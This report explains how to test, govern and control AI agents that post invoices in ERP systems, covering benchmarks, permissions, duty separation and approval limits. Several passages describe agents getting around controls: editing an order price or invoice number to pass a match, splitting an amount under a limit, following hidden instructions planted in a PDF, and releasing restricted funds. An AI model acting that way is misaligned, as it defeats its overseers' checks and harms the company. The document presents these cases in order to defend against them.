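A benchmark for agents gives them a copy of a business's files or systems, a goal and some tools, then compares the outcome with a prepared answer. Results from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) tested sales, service and pricing tasks on synthetic data in a Salesforce system, with 4,280 task instances, according to The Decoder. Leading agents succeeded about 58% of the time on tasks that took one exchange and about 35% on those that took several. They also showed little awareness of confidentiality. Instructions to protect data helped, but often made the agents worse at the task.

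AccountingBench compared agents with a human accountant in closing the books of one real software company. In *FINCH* (2025), GPT-5.1 Pro passed 38.4% of 172 spreadsheet-based finance and accounting workflows.

Scores have risen quickly since then. When *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of work in investment banking, consulting and law, launched in January, the best agent got 24.0% of tasks right on the first try. The leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now shows 84.2%, though the two figures may not be based on the same tasks and scoring.

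Three other 2026 sources come closer to the invoice run or set a stricter standard. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) introduces ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used ERP system. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports the newest results for the APEX-Accounting benchmark; Mercor also sells data for training AI. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, people judge an agent's finished project against a paid professional's.

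| Test | Work | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Accounting, as published by Benchek and colleagues | 160 month-end tasks in ten invented companies | Average share of grading criteria met | 56.4%, Claude Fable 5 |
| APEX-Accounting, current leaderboard from Mercor | 100 month-end tasks | Average share of grading criteria met | 71.5%, Gemini 4 Argon |
| ERP-Bench, from Rana and Ivanov | Purchasing and manufacturing in Odoo | Runs that obeyed every rule, over ten set-ups | 25.9% |
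| τ³-Banking, on the leaderboard from Mercor | Bank customer support under 700 policy documents | Outcomes in the bank's systems | 59.8%, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Paid projects, from Center for AI Safety | Projects a professional has also completed | Work judged at least as good as the professional's | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 |

The two APEX-Accounting scores come from different numbers of tasks, so the 15-point difference may not reflect progress alone. The 25.9% figure for ERP-Bench pools ten set-ups, some much stronger than others, so it understates the best agent's performance. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 60.7% of the tasks at least once in five attempts when it worked through code, and 38.3% when it clicked through the screens as a person would. The average cost per task was $5.37 through code and $76.88 through a browser tool. A buyer should therefore ask how a vendor's agent connects to the ERP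 system as well as which model it uses.

A spending limit can matter just as much. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria when Benchek and colleagues capped each run at $1, and 55.2% when they capped it at $50. Under the same cap, runs that spent more tended to score the same or worse, probably because harder tasks take longer. A company could therefore send unusually long runs to a person.

Benchmarks can also be flawed. Rana and Ivanov cite an earlier test, τ-bench, in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks because the checker accepted empty answers. In ERP-Bench, an agent that does nothing scores zero on all 300 tasks.

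### Why a capable agent may still be unreliable

An agent that scores 71.5% would not necessarily post 71.5% of a company's invoices correctly. Benchek and colleagues chose the APEX-Accounting tasks partly because three leading models had done badly on them, and an ordinary invoice with a matching order is much easier. But the score also includes credit for partly completed tasks, and a half-correct journal entry may be useless to an accountant.

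The researchers ran each model eight times on every task. No model completed more than 21.5% of tasks at least once, or more than 2.6% all eight times. Requiring success in all eight runs is a strict test, because an agent that is right 90% of the time would pass it only 43% of the time. It suits recurring work, such as a monthly reconciliation. For an invoice that is processed once, the success rate of a single run is a better measure.

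METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, separates ability from reliability by reporting two time horizons for a model. The 50% time horizon is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time, and is usually several times shorter. A model that can sometimes finish a day's work may therefore be dependable only on much shorter tasks. Even an 80% success rate is far too low for an accounts department, because an agent working at that rate would get 2,000 of 10,000 invoices wrong.

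The best evidence in agents' favor comes from a comparison with accountants. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave simplified versions of four month-end tasks to 12 licensed accountants who averaged about five and a half years' experience. They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

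This weakens any argument that compares agents with a clerk who never makes mistakes. But the tasks rewarded close attention to instructions and files, which models are good at. One overlooked number could make much of the answer wrong. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company. Barton says the results don't show that accountants are replaceable.

Twenty perfect attempts are also too few to establish the reliability an invoice process needs. An agent that failed one run in ten would still complete 20 in a row about 12% of the time. To be reasonably confident that an agent is right at least 99% of the time, a company would need about 300 faultless test runs on a range of invoices like its own, rather than repeats of four tasks.

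### How a run goes wrong

The most common serious error in the accounting tests was a wrong answer that looked right. Benchek and colleagues used another model to classify 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models. Between 59% and 79% of each model's failures were reasoning errors, and none were tool-use errors. The agent typically found the right documents and often calculated the right intermediate figures, but then applied the wrong basis or authority. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. The entry would balance and have a document attached, so a reviewer would need to know what counts as permission to catch the error.

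Another run shows that two records can match and both be wrong. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was asked to check a law firm's record of costs paid on behalf of clients. It found that the detailed record and the ledger both stood at zero, corrected the labels on $2,950 of costs and concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment. But both balances left out $23,500 in lawyers' fees, which the firm had recorded as an expense instead of an asset. The agent had found the bills but never opened the document that set out how to treat them, and it missed the error.

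An agent can also take the right action on the wrong record. For example, a supplier may have a vendor entry for each of two branches, and the agent may post the chair invoice to the wrong branch, with the correct amount, date and ledger account. ERP-Bench partly tests for this by checking that records unrelated to the task remain unchanged. A company can do the same in its own trials by comparing the whole test database before and after a run, instead of checking only the invoice.

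Agents often repeat an action because the reply to their first attempt was lost. The agent posts the $6,100 invoice, the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, and the agent posts it again. One of the harnesses that Benchek and colleagues tested blocks any tool call identical to an earlier one, but a second attempt with a slightly different description would get through. The ERP system's check for a repeated supplier and invoice number can catch that duplicate, provided the agent doesn't alter the number to get past an error message.

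That last step would complete the task at the expense of the policy behind it. KPMG warns that agents may exploit loopholes or override controls as they try to finish efficiently. Suppose a supplier bills the chairs at $126, 5% above the order price, and the invoice fails the match. An agent told to clear every invoice by the end of the day could change the order price to $126 and run the match again. The invoice would pass and the records would agree, although the company never accepted the price. Permissions that keep the agent from editing orders would block this shortcut.

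The ERP-Bench results suggest that broken rules are a bigger problem than poor judgement about costs. When agents obeyed every rule, their plans scored 93.4 out of 100 for cost and similar goals. As tasks became harder, performance fell mainly because the agents broke explicit requirements. Rana and Ivanov graded the final records, so the figures don't show whether an agent overlooked a rule or found it and went ahead anyway. The effect on the company's accounts is the same, but clearer instructions might help with oversights and do little to stop an agent from knowingly breaking a rule. A company therefore shouldn't rely on instructions alone to keep an agent within its task.

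Incoming documents can also contain hidden instructions that an agent follows as if they came from the company.

### An accrual that nobody recorded

Some failures omit an entry, so reviewers have no wrong entry to find. In a case described by COSO, a supplier switched to quarterly billing, and an accounting team's automated expense system stopped recording the monthly accrual, which is a cost incurred but not yet billed. COSO doesn't call the system an agent, but an agent with the same job could fail in the same way.

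This example, with invented figures, shows how such an error reaches the month-end close. A maintenance firm has always billed the fictional company $3,000 a month. From April it does the same work but plans to send one bill for $9,000 at the end of June. At the end of April, the system should record $3,000 as a cost and as a debt to the supplier. But the system doesn't recognise the new billing pattern and records nothing, so April's costs and debts are both $3,000 too low.

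The usual checks do not detect the missing entry. Three-way matching cannot run because no invoice has arrived. The ledger still balances because both sides of the entry are missing, and the bank reconciliation agrees because no money has moved. A search for deliveries without invoices might find chairs that were delivered but not invoiced, but it could miss a repair visit because staff may not have recorded it as a delivery.

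The remaining check is the month-end variance analysis, where COSO's team found its omission. At the fictional company, this analysis would show maintenance costs $3,000 below the usual level, and an accountant would have to find out why. In COSO's case, that investigation lengthened the close. If no one at the fictional company noticed the shortfall, maintenance costs for April and May would each be $3,000 too low, and June's would include the full $9,000.

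COSO's team added an alert for changes in billing patterns, a review of the accrual logic by the controller (the head of accounting) at every close, and variance limits that trigger an immediate investigation. The alert is the most useful because it can flag a problem before the accounts are wrong. Whether the variance limits catch an error depends on where the company sets them. If it spends $100,000 a month on maintenance and investigates differences above 5%, a missing $3,000 won't trigger an investigation. Comparing costs supplier by supplier would reveal it, since this supplier's cost would have dropped to zero.

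## Giving an agent an identity, permissions and separate duties

An agent's account must be allowed to edit purchase orders before the agent can raise an order price to match an invoice. The company therefore has to decide, before the agent first runs, what it may access. The company also needs a log that distinguishes the agent's changes from everyone else's.

### Five steps before the first run

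The fictional company prepares its invoice agent in five steps.

| Step | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Register it | Posts supplier invoices and schedules payments; the finance systems team built it |
| Name an owner | The accounts payable manager answers for its purpose, and a systems analyst maintains it |
| Give it an identity | Its own user account, which no person or other program uses |
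| List its tools and records | Reads invoices, orders and deliveries; runs the match; posts invoices; schedules payments |
| Grant the least access that suffices | No right to edit orders, suppliers, bank details or the 2% tolerance, or to release payments |

Workday's *Setup Considerations* describes a register for agents that Workday, its partners or the customer built. Each entry lists the agent's skills and the tools it may use, and an administrator has to register, configure and activate the agent before anyone can use it. Several of the register's reports, including those on usage, cover only the agents that Workday built. A company with agents from several vendors would have to collect that information about the other agents elsewhere.

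Microsoft Entra Agent ID, an identity service for agents, splits responsibility for each agent between a sponsor and an owner. The sponsor answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it, while the owner manages its settings and credentials. Only the sponsor is compulsory. If an employee creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, the employee usually becomes the sponsor automatically. A completed sponsor field therefore doesn't prove that anyone with authority over the process agreed to take responsibility. Microsoft also warns that dormant agents can keep their access long after their purpose has ended, so the company needs to replace any sponsor who leaves.

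A company can find the least access an agent needs by recording a person doing the task and granting only the permissions used in the recording. Microsoft suggests this for Business Central, its ERP system for smaller companies. A recording of ordinary invoices will leave out rare work such as credit notes, so the agent will fail on the first one, and the company can then decide whether to extend its access. This is safer than starting with broad access and relying on someone to notice which permissions the agent doesn't use.

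An organization can easily give an agent broad access by accident. Microsoft's larger finance applications offer agents a connection based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to software. According to Microsoft, adding this connection gives an agent every tool on the server, so the agent's security role has to limit its access. Microsoft also says the connection excludes the forms for assigning user roles and configuring separation of duties, so an agent can't use them to widen its own access.

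Entra also bars agents from the most powerful directory roles, such as Global Administrator. But Microsoft does allow them to hold others, including Dynamics 365 Administrator and Exchange Administrator, so a company can still give an agent far more power than it needs to process an invoice.

### Whose rights the agent uses

An agent can act with the rights of the person who started it, its own account, or a service account that several programs share. The choice determines what the agent can do and whose name appears in the log.

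| Arrangement | What limits the agent | Name in the log | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's delegated rights | The user's rights, sometimes narrowed further | The user, ideally with the agent beside them | The agent inherits any excess access |
| Agent's own account | The rights of that account | The agent | Someone can trigger work they have no right to do themselves |
| Shared service account | The combined rights of every program that uses it | The shared account | Nobody can tell which program acted |

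Delegation is safest when the agent gets only the permissions that both it and the user have. In Microsoft's example for Business Central, the user is allowed to post sales orders but the agent isn't, so the agent can't post them when acting for that user. It also can't read the list of items, because the user lacks that permission even though the agent has it.

The audit log is harder to get right. When an agent uses the identity of the person who invoked it, the log shows its actions as that person's, according to Glean, which sells agents for workplace search and other tasks. If a clerk at the fictional company posts 40 invoices by hand and an agent posts 400 in her name, an auditor can't pick out the agent's 400 to test them. Workday's *Agent Security* describes a better record, which lists the agent under "By User" and the clerk under "On Behalf Of User".

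An agent with its own account can work at night without using anyone else's permissions, and the log shows clearly which actions it took. However, the person who triggers the agent may not be allowed to do what it does. For example, an email from a supplier, who can't post invoices, can start an agent that posts one. Because posting invoices is the agent's job, the company has to set limits on the agent's account itself.

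A shared service account is the worst of the three. Suppose two agents and an old payment script all use one account at the fictional company. The script releases payments, so the account needs that permission, and the invoice agent gets it too. If 70 wrong postings appear, the company may have to stop all three programs to find the cause. KPMG warns that shared service accounts weaken the audit trail. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends giving the agent its own identity even when it acts for a user.

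Delegation also requires a program that can obtain access in a user's name. Oracle tells customers to treat such a program as highly privileged. Anyone who took it over might be able to act as both the treasurer and a purchasing clerk, with each action logged under the wrong person's name.

### What SAP and its competitors promise

According to a customer brief dated 17 June (SAP, 2026), every Joule Agent has a unique identity that SAP manages centrally. When an agent acts for a person, it holds only a subset of that person's permissions, and the system enforces the limit. Agents go through the same role checks, approval workflows and audit logging as employees.

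SAP says the log answers four questions about every action. The table applies them to a faulty run on the chair invoice.

| SAP's question | What the log would show |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | The invoice agent, by its own identity |
| What was it authorised to do? | The exact permissions it held at that moment |
| What did it actually do? | Tried to edit the order and was blocked; posted $6,100 to office supplies |
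| On whose behalf? | The clerk who authorised it, and the scope of that authority |

The blocked attempt is especially useful because it shows that the agent tried to get around the match, whereas a log of only successful actions would show an ordinary posting. But a reviewer can answer all four questions from the log even when the posting is wrong, as it is here, where the agent posted chairs as office supplies instead of furniture. To learn why the agent chose office supplies, the reviewer would also need the documents and instructions the model read.

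These are SAP's own claims, and the brief includes no tests of them. It also ties the permission limit to work done for a human user, and gives only a general assurance that the usual role checks apply to an agent that runs on a schedule. A customer can test part of this by asking an agent in a test system to do something forbidden, then looking for the refusal in the log. Oracle's *Identity propagation, agent-team building blocks, security personas, and layered controls* recommends the same kind of test, such as having a manager ask for the record of an employee on someone else's team.

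The next table compares what the vendors say in their own documentation. None of it is independent evidence.

| Vendor | Agent acting for a user | Agent running in the background | What a customer should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | Subset of the user's permissions | Own identity under normal role checks | Whether refused actions reach the log |
| Oracle | The user's roles and data rules | Service account for scheduled runs | What the service account may do |
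| Microsoft, Business Central (preview) | Overlap of the user's and agent's permissions | Payables Agent runs in the context of the user who activated it | Whose rights apply after someone answers a question |
| Workday | Overlap of the user's permissions and the agent's skills | The agent's own permissions only | Whether each mode has a separate account |
| Salesforce | The permissions of a designated "running user" | The same | Which user that is |

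The vendors largely agree about an agent that works for a signed-in user. Salesforce assigns every agent a "running user" and elsewhere advises designing permissions specifically for the agent instead of copying a person's. The differences between vendors matter more for background work, which is most of what an invoice agent does. In that case, safety depends on how tightly an administrator has limited one account's permissions.

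In Business Central, if an agent stops to ask for help, the task continues with the permissions of whoever answers, limited to those the agent's own account also has. This may surprise a reviewer. Suppose a clerk who can't post invoices starts a task, and the agent's account can post them. The agent asks which ledger account to use for a furniture purchase, and a controller who can post invoices answers. The controller's answer also gives the task permission to post invoices.

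A user's excess access matters more with an agent than with a copilot, because the agent can act on it. In *What to Know Before Deploying AI Agents in Dynamics 365*, a post from the consulting firm Protiviti, Guthrie points out that agents also inherit duty conflicts from the people who invoke them. For example, a clerk may never have used the right to create suppliers that she kept from an old job, but an agent working in her name could use it on its first day.

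### Five duties and three designs

The chair company divides invoice work into five duties. Here "pay" means releasing the money, and "approve" can mean either a manager's decision or the invoice passing the three-way match. Each cell gives the risk if one actor holds both duties.

| | Enter invoice | Approve | Pay | Reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Create supplier** | Bill the company from an invented supplier | Approve an invented supplier's bills | Send money to an invented supplier | Hide a false supplier record |
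| **Enter invoice** | | Approve a false invoice | Pay a false invoice | Hide a false entry |
| **Approve** | | | Pay without a second check | Hide a bad approval |
| **Pay** | | | | Hide a false payment |

All ten pairs conflict, though not equally. BDO's *Modernizing Segregation of Duties* advises companies to rank conflicts by value, fraud exposure, volume and effect on operations. For most companies, creating a supplier record and paying that supplier would rank near the top. Where companies can't separate two duties, they can add a compensating control such as an independent review.

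The company considers three designs. In each of them, an accountant reconciles the bank account.

| Design | Conflicting pairs within one account | Conflicting pairs across the whole process |
|---|---|---|
| One agent creates suppliers, enters and approves invoices, and pays | 6 | 6 |
| Four agents do one of those duties each, under an orchestrator that directs them all | 0 | Up to 6 |
| One agent enters invoices; the match or a manager approves; other people create suppliers and pay | 0 | 0 |

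The first design fails. The second passes an ordinary access review because no account holds two duties. But if the other agents do whatever the orchestrator asks, an error or hidden instruction that reaches it can lead them to create a supplier, enter its invoice, and approve and pay it. The number of real conflicts depends on what each agent checks for itself. An approval agent that looks up the order and delivery in the company's records is harder to mislead than one that accepts the orchestrator's summary.

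The third design passes, provided the agent can't influence the match. In an example from Microsoft's guidance on segregation of duties, different people maintain supplier records, acknowledge deliveries and process payments. The chair company's matrix doesn't include deliveries. If the agent could record them, the agent could make an invoice for undelivered chairs pass the match. The company should add receiving goods as a sixth duty and not give the agent permission to do it.

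### Whether two agents on one model are independent

Two agents with separate accounts may still rely on the same model to make their decisions. KPMG contrasts this with a team of people, whose different perspectives provide natural checks. If the model mistakes a credit note for an invoice, the agent that enters it and the agent that approves it may both do so.

Segregation of duties works partly by limiting access, whatever the people involved believe. Two clerks who trained together and use the same manual share blind spots, but a company can still separate their duties so that the clerk who enters a false invoice can't pay it. An agent's account works the same way. If hidden text in a PDF takes control of the invoice agent, that agent still can't release money. And if the payment agent receives only a supplier number, an amount and a due date, the hidden text never reaches it.

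Giving two agents separate permissions limits what one compromised agent can do, but it doesn't make the second agent a good reviewer of the first. The second agent is more likely to catch the first one's mistakes if the two tend to make different ones.

A company can measure how often two agents make the same mistakes by giving both the same 1,000 wrong invoices. Suppose each agent misses 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 10 invoices would get past both. If 70 get past both, the second agent catches only 30 of the 100 that the first one misses. The company should then have a person or a fixed rule approve the invoices, even though the agents have properly separated accounts.

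It should repeat the test when the models change. KPMG asks whether an orchestrator can choose the model for each task. If it can, two agents that ran on different models during testing may later run on the same one.

### The case of the 87 commissions

A flaw can also lie between systems even when each system's own controls work. In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), who work for the accounting and consulting firm PwC, describe a global technology company with agents on four platforms.

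In their account, a Salesforce agent qualified sales leads and prepared quotes. When a deal closed, it handed the deal to an Oracle agent, which posted the revenue. An SAP agent bought the outside services needed to deliver what the company had sold, and a Workday agent updated commission plans using the same deals. Each platform's security team had approved its agent's permissions, and no single agent had conflicting access.

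Nothing raised an alarm for nine months, until internal auditors compared data from the different systems by hand and found 87 deals on which the commission exceeded the margin left after outside costs. The Oracle agent had posted revenue before those costs were fully visible, and nobody had reviewed the economics of each deal as a whole.

In a hypothetical example, a salesperson closes a $100,000 deal and earns an 8% commission, or $8,000. The company then buys $94,000 of outside services to fulfil the deal. The remaining $6,000 doesn't cover the commission, so the company loses $2,000, even though the sale, the purchase and the commission each followed the rules of their own system.

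Acciarri and Sullivan don't name the company, and they give no documents, dollar amounts or total number of deals. Their account is unverified, and PwC sells advice on this kind of problem. Even if every detail is true, the agents may not have been the main cause. A plan that calculates commission from revenue could overpay people in a company with no AI. The agents made the fault easier to miss, because the work passed through four systems with no employee involved who might have noticed the cost.

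### Checks across the whole transaction

Reviewing each platform again would not have caught the 87 commissions. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend controls that follow the transaction, starting with a shared identifier and a central log. In the example above, the quote would get a deal number that the revenue entry, service purchase and commission would also carry. A rule could then hold the commission until the outside costs arrive and send the deal to a person if the commission exceeds the margin.

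The company can use the same log to check whether duties are separate across agents. For supplier invoices, it could search for any payment where one orchestrator directed agents to create the supplier, enter the invoice and release the money. Acciarri and Sullivan also want the search to run continuously, since an agent may behave differently when its inputs or context change.

They suggest testing whether the records are good enough by having an auditor pick one agent-run transaction at random and ask the company to reconstruct it, from the first action to the final posting, in every system involved. The test may expose gaps. For example, if one purchase of outside services covers ten deals, no single deal number fits, and someone has to divide the cost among them before the margin check can work.

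The orchestration layer, the software that passes tasks, data and decisions between agents and platforms, needs its own controls. Anyone who can change its routing can make invoices bypass the approval agent without changing that agent's permissions. Acciarri and Sullivan would give it the change management, access controls and monitoring that a company applies to any system affecting its accounts.

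### Who may build an agent and who may approve its work

These checks cover only the agents the company knows about. Employees can build agents with low-code tools, which need little or no programming, and the IT department may never know. Like COSO, KPMG recommends an inventory of agents. It also asks whether the company lists the tools people can use to create them. This second list is shorter, and the company can use it to work out where to look for agents missing from the inventory.

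Default settings are also worth checking. According to Microsoft, most users in recent versions of Business Central have a basic permission set that lets them create agents of types supplied by installed extensions. Administrators can restrict this by user, agent type and company. Only users with an administrator's permissions can design a new agent in the product's design tool.

Oracle advises customers to separate the right to build an agent, the right to run it and access to its service account. Otherwise, an employee who lacks the right to release payments might build an agent that releases them through an account with broader rights. In Oracle's AI Agent Studio, users need an additional privilege to schedule an agent to run under a service account.

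COSO's advice to separate the people who configure a system from those who review its output applies to agents too. BDO treats the ability to change workflows, approval paths or tolerances as a possible control weakness, much like a traditional access conflict. Suppose the fictional company's agent is instructed to send every new supplier's first invoice to a reviewer. A manager deletes that instruction on Monday and approves the agent's batch on Tuesday. The batch contains the first invoice from a supplier nobody has checked, and only that manager knows the review was removed.

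Microsoft's Payables Agent, a preview feature in Business Central, only partly separates configuring the agent from reviewing its work. According to Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent (preview)*, an administrator can give some users a "Can configure" right and let others work only on the agent's tasks, such as reviewing and confirming its steps, without changing its settings. But the document describes no control that stops a user with the configuration right from also reviewing tasks, so the company has to assign the two jobs to different people itself.

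A company with a two-person finance team may not be able to do that. Instead, the system could send a list of every change to the agent's instructions, tools and permissions directly to the owner or an outside accountant, who would compare it with the invoices the agent handled after each change.

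## Placing approvals, limits and reversals in an agent's run

The fictional company's invoice agent has permission to post invoices, so no access rule stops it from posting the chairs to office supplies. The company still has to decide which actions a person must approve and how much the agent may post alone. It also needs a way to stop the agent and repair what it has done.

### Choosing a control for each action

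COSO advises companies to choose controls by the effect of a possible error, how fast the harm could spread and how hard the error would be to detect. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a paper on agents in accounting from the consulting firm Uniqus Consultech, also considers whether the company can reverse the action.

The company can rate each action on these four points and then pick a control. The run can stop at an approval gate until someone accepts, changes or rejects the proposed action. The action can wait for a set time, during which someone can cancel it. Or the agent can act at once and a person can review the result later.

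Reversibility should usually come first. If the company can't undo an expensive action without someone else's help, a person should approve it beforehand. A delay is enough if the harm comes some time after the action and somebody checks during the wait. Review afterwards suits actions that are easy to undo and whose errors are noticed before they spread. Adding the four ratings into one score would be a mistake, because noticing a payment to a fraudster quickly doesn't make it easier to recover.

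| Action | Value at stake | Reversible? | Speed of spread | Ease of detection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order or invoice | None directly | Nothing to reverse | None | The log shows it | No approval, but limited access |
| Draft an email | None until someone sends it | Yes, delete it | None | Depends on the reader's care | Approval before sending |
| Post an invoice | The invoice amount | Yes, with a second entry | Reaches a payment run in days or weeks | A wrong account can go unnoticed | Automatic within limits, then review |
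| Change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment to that supplier | The record, but perhaps not the payments | Next payment run | Hard until the supplier complains | Approval, then a delay |
| Release a payment | The payment amount | Only with others' help | Immediate | Hard if the account is wrong | Approval |

Changing bank details moves no money, so a rule based only on the amount of a transaction would let it through. Uniqus Consultech recommends verifying the change independently and placing a hold before the next payment run. In the fictional company, an employee phones the supplier on a known number, and the new account can't receive money for five working days. The supplier also gets a notice at its old address, so it has time to object if the employee was deceived.

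Reading needs no approval, even though a PDF may contain a hidden instruction, because the controls on later actions limit what that instruction can achieve. *User confirmation*, guidance from Workato, which sells automation software, also recommends always asking for confirmation before irreversible actions and never before reads, because confirming reads adds work without preventing any meaningful risk.

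### How current products pause and ask

Microsoft's Payables Agent, part of the Business Central ERP system, stops before the ledger changes. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it reads PDF invoices from a mailbox, looks for the supplier, suggests ledger accounts and creates a draft. A person must approve creating a supplier record and converting a draft into a purchase invoice, and the agent never posts an invoice without explicit human approval.

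Microsoft's *Supervise agent activities* describes a review in which the user opens a waiting task, corrects the content or writes an instruction, and selects "Confirm". On the document, an icon marks each field the agent changed and gives the agent's reason, such as "most frequently used value". The icon is white for standard confidence and orange for low confidence. Selecting "Done" records the reviewer's name and the date, but not whether the reviewer compared the fields with the PDF. Instructions apply only to the current step, so a clerk who corrects the same mistake every day should ask for a change to the agent's setup.

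The Sales Order Agent, also in Business Central, can require four confirmations for one order. In the process Microsoft describes, a reviewer confirms the customer's first email, then the quote and the reply that carries it, and later the customer's acceptance email. The agent then converts the quote into an order and asks the reviewer to approve the message confirming it. Because the order already exists at this point, a reviewer who spots a mistake can stop the message but must also correct or cancel the order.

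Settings can remove some of these steps. Microsoft's *Set up Sales Order Agent* describes how an administrator chooses what review incoming messages need, with separate settings for registered and unregistered senders. By default, all messages from both are reviewed. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, users always approve outgoing messages. But *Introduction to the Sales Order Agent in Business Central*, from the user-group site Dynamics Communities, describes settings for whether all quotes require review and whether quotes are converted into orders automatically. Customers should check which steps their own release and settings still include.

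Oracle's *Keep humans in control of AI-generated content* describes a "Human Approval" step that customers can place in a workflow. The step halts the run and sends a reviewer a request by chat or email. In one version, the reviewer can approve or reject the work. In another, they can approve it or ask for changes, which sends the run back to an earlier step, up to a set number of times. Email requests also have a time limit in minutes, hours or days, after which the run resumes. The designer has to make sure that an unanswered request leads to a refusal or another reviewer, because otherwise the run could continue as if the work had been approved.

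In Salesforce, the user must confirm the assistant's changes to CRM records. According to Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker*, the assistant works with the current user's permissions but doesn't check them until the user confirms. A salesperson might therefore review and confirm a proposed change before learning that they don't have permission to make it. Administrators can switch off record changes for individual data sources.

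Agentforce Vibes, a Salesforce tool for developers, separates actions by how much damage they can do. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* describes a setting, off by default, that automatically approves non-destructive changes made through certain tools. Deploying and deleting still need approval unless the user changes the setting for a specific tool. But the safety guardrails have no effect in "Bypass (trust all)" mode, so a company should find out who can select it.

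A confirmation in a chat window works only if somebody is there to answer it. Glean's agents normally ask before they change anything, but Glean's *Run actions without user confirmation* explains that this blocks scheduled agents because no user is present. A setting lets them continue without asking. For an invoice agent that runs at night, it would be safer to queue the changes for approval in the morning. Creatio, a CRM vendor, sends approval requests to a delegated approver by default, but can instead let the user confirm in the chat. The default is better for payments and supplier changes, because the alternative lets employees approve their own requests.

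In any product, the reviewer needs to understand the request. A clerk can judge "Post $6,100 for 50 office chairs to furniture" much faster than "Post 6100 to 1520 for V-20817", even if the coded version is correct. Workato advises builders to check that a confirmation shows readable values instead of internal codes. They have to do this in a real conversation because the product's test mode doesn't reproduce the confirmation step.

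### Automatic posting above a confidence score

In COSO's example of a fictional company, the reconciliation agent posts automatically only when its confidence meets a validated threshold and there are no policy exceptions. To validate a threshold for an error rate below 0.3%, the company would need to check about 1,000 past results that scored above the threshold and find no errors. If it finds any, it needs a larger sample or a higher threshold.

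The second condition matters because a confidence score does not reflect the amount at stake. The company should therefore list the exceptions that always go to a person, such as a new supplier or an amount over a fixed limit.

A change to the threshold needs more than one person's approval. At the fictional company, the accounts payable manager proposes the change, the controller approves it and a systems analyst enters it. Neither the agent nor the clerks who clear the queue can change the threshold. The request names the earlier setting so that the analyst can restore it.

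The company then checks the invoices that the change affects. Suppose it lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.93, and 500 more invoices a month post automatically. If 3% of those are wrong, a random sample of 100 from the 500 will almost certainly contain at least one error. A sample of 100 from all automatic postings would include only about five of those invoices, and probably none of the five would be wrong.

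COSO also suggests tracking how often staff reverse or override postings. If reversals rise from 30 to 90 a month after the company changes a threshold, it should restore the old one while it investigates.

### What it costs to approve 10,000 invoices

Suppose clerks at the fictional company approve all 10,000 of the month's invoices and spend two minutes on each. That takes 333 hours. If the agent instead posts 9,000 automatically and clerks spend three times as long, six minutes, on each of the 1,000 difficult ones, the work takes 100 hours.

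If 0.3% of the automatic postings are wrong, the agent makes 27 errors a month. At an average of $2,000 each, they put $54,000 a month at risk. The company can correct many of them before payment and may recover some of the money afterward, so it should lose less than that.

Having clerks approve every invoice would reduce that risk but not remove it. If they catch 60% of the 27 errors in their two-minute checks, they protect about $32,000. If the company would otherwise have lost 40% of that, the checks save about $13,000, slightly more than the $11,700 cost of the extra 233 hours at $50 an hour. If the company finds most wrong postings before the payment run anyway, the checks cost more than they save.

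A value limit makes better use of the clerks' time. Suppose 600 of the 9,000 invoices are for more than $5,000, and two of these are wrong by a total of $30,000. The company has a clerk review all 600, at six minutes each.

| Design | Review time a month | Posted without review | Wrong among those | At risk in unreviewed postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks approve everything | 333 hours | 0 | 0 | $0 |
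| Automatic posting for 9,000 | 100 hours | 9,000 | 27 | $54,000 |
| Automatic posting with a $5,000 limit | 160 hours | 8,400 | 25 | $24,000 |

The limit adds 60 hours, or $3,000. If clerks catch 60% of errors here too, they protect $18,000 on average, or $6 for each dollar spent. Approving everything protects less than $3 for each extra dollar. These figures are invented, but a company can do the same calculation with its own error rate and invoice sizes.

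### Limits that hold when someone splits the amount

Oracle's *Add Human Approval to Your AI Agent* shows a simple value limit. An agent approves expense claims under $50 and sends larger ones to a manager. An employee could split a $90 dinner into two $45 claims, and the manager would see neither.

Supplier invoices have the same weakness. Suppose a fraudster bills the fictional company $24,000 in five invoices of $4,800 each. All are below the $5,000 limit, so the agent could post them without review. The company therefore also limits automatic postings to a total of $10,000 per supplier in any seven days. The first two invoices bring the total to $9,600. The third would raise it to $14,400, so that invoice goes to a clerk, who can also see the first two.

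The seven-day period should move forward with each posting. If it restarted every Monday, the fraudster could get two invoices through on Friday and two more on Monday, for a total of $19,200. The company should also keep a total for each bank account, because a fraudster may use five supplier names but collect all the money in one account. Regular suppliers with large bills will need higher limits, which the company can base on their signed contracts.

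An agent might split an amount by itself. Microsoft says its Sales Order Agent can try to resolve an error by reading the message on the screen and adjusting what it enters. If an invoice agent worked the same way and the ERP system rejected a $6,100 posting as too large, the agent might enter $3,050 twice. The $10,000 cumulative limit wouldn't stop it, since the total is only $6,100. The company should add up all postings for the same invoice before it applies the $5,000 limit.

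The ERP system or another program outside the model, not the agent's instructions, should enforce these limits and count all agents' postings together. Uniqus Consultech also says limits should be enforced technically and that project teams shouldn't be able to relax them on their own.

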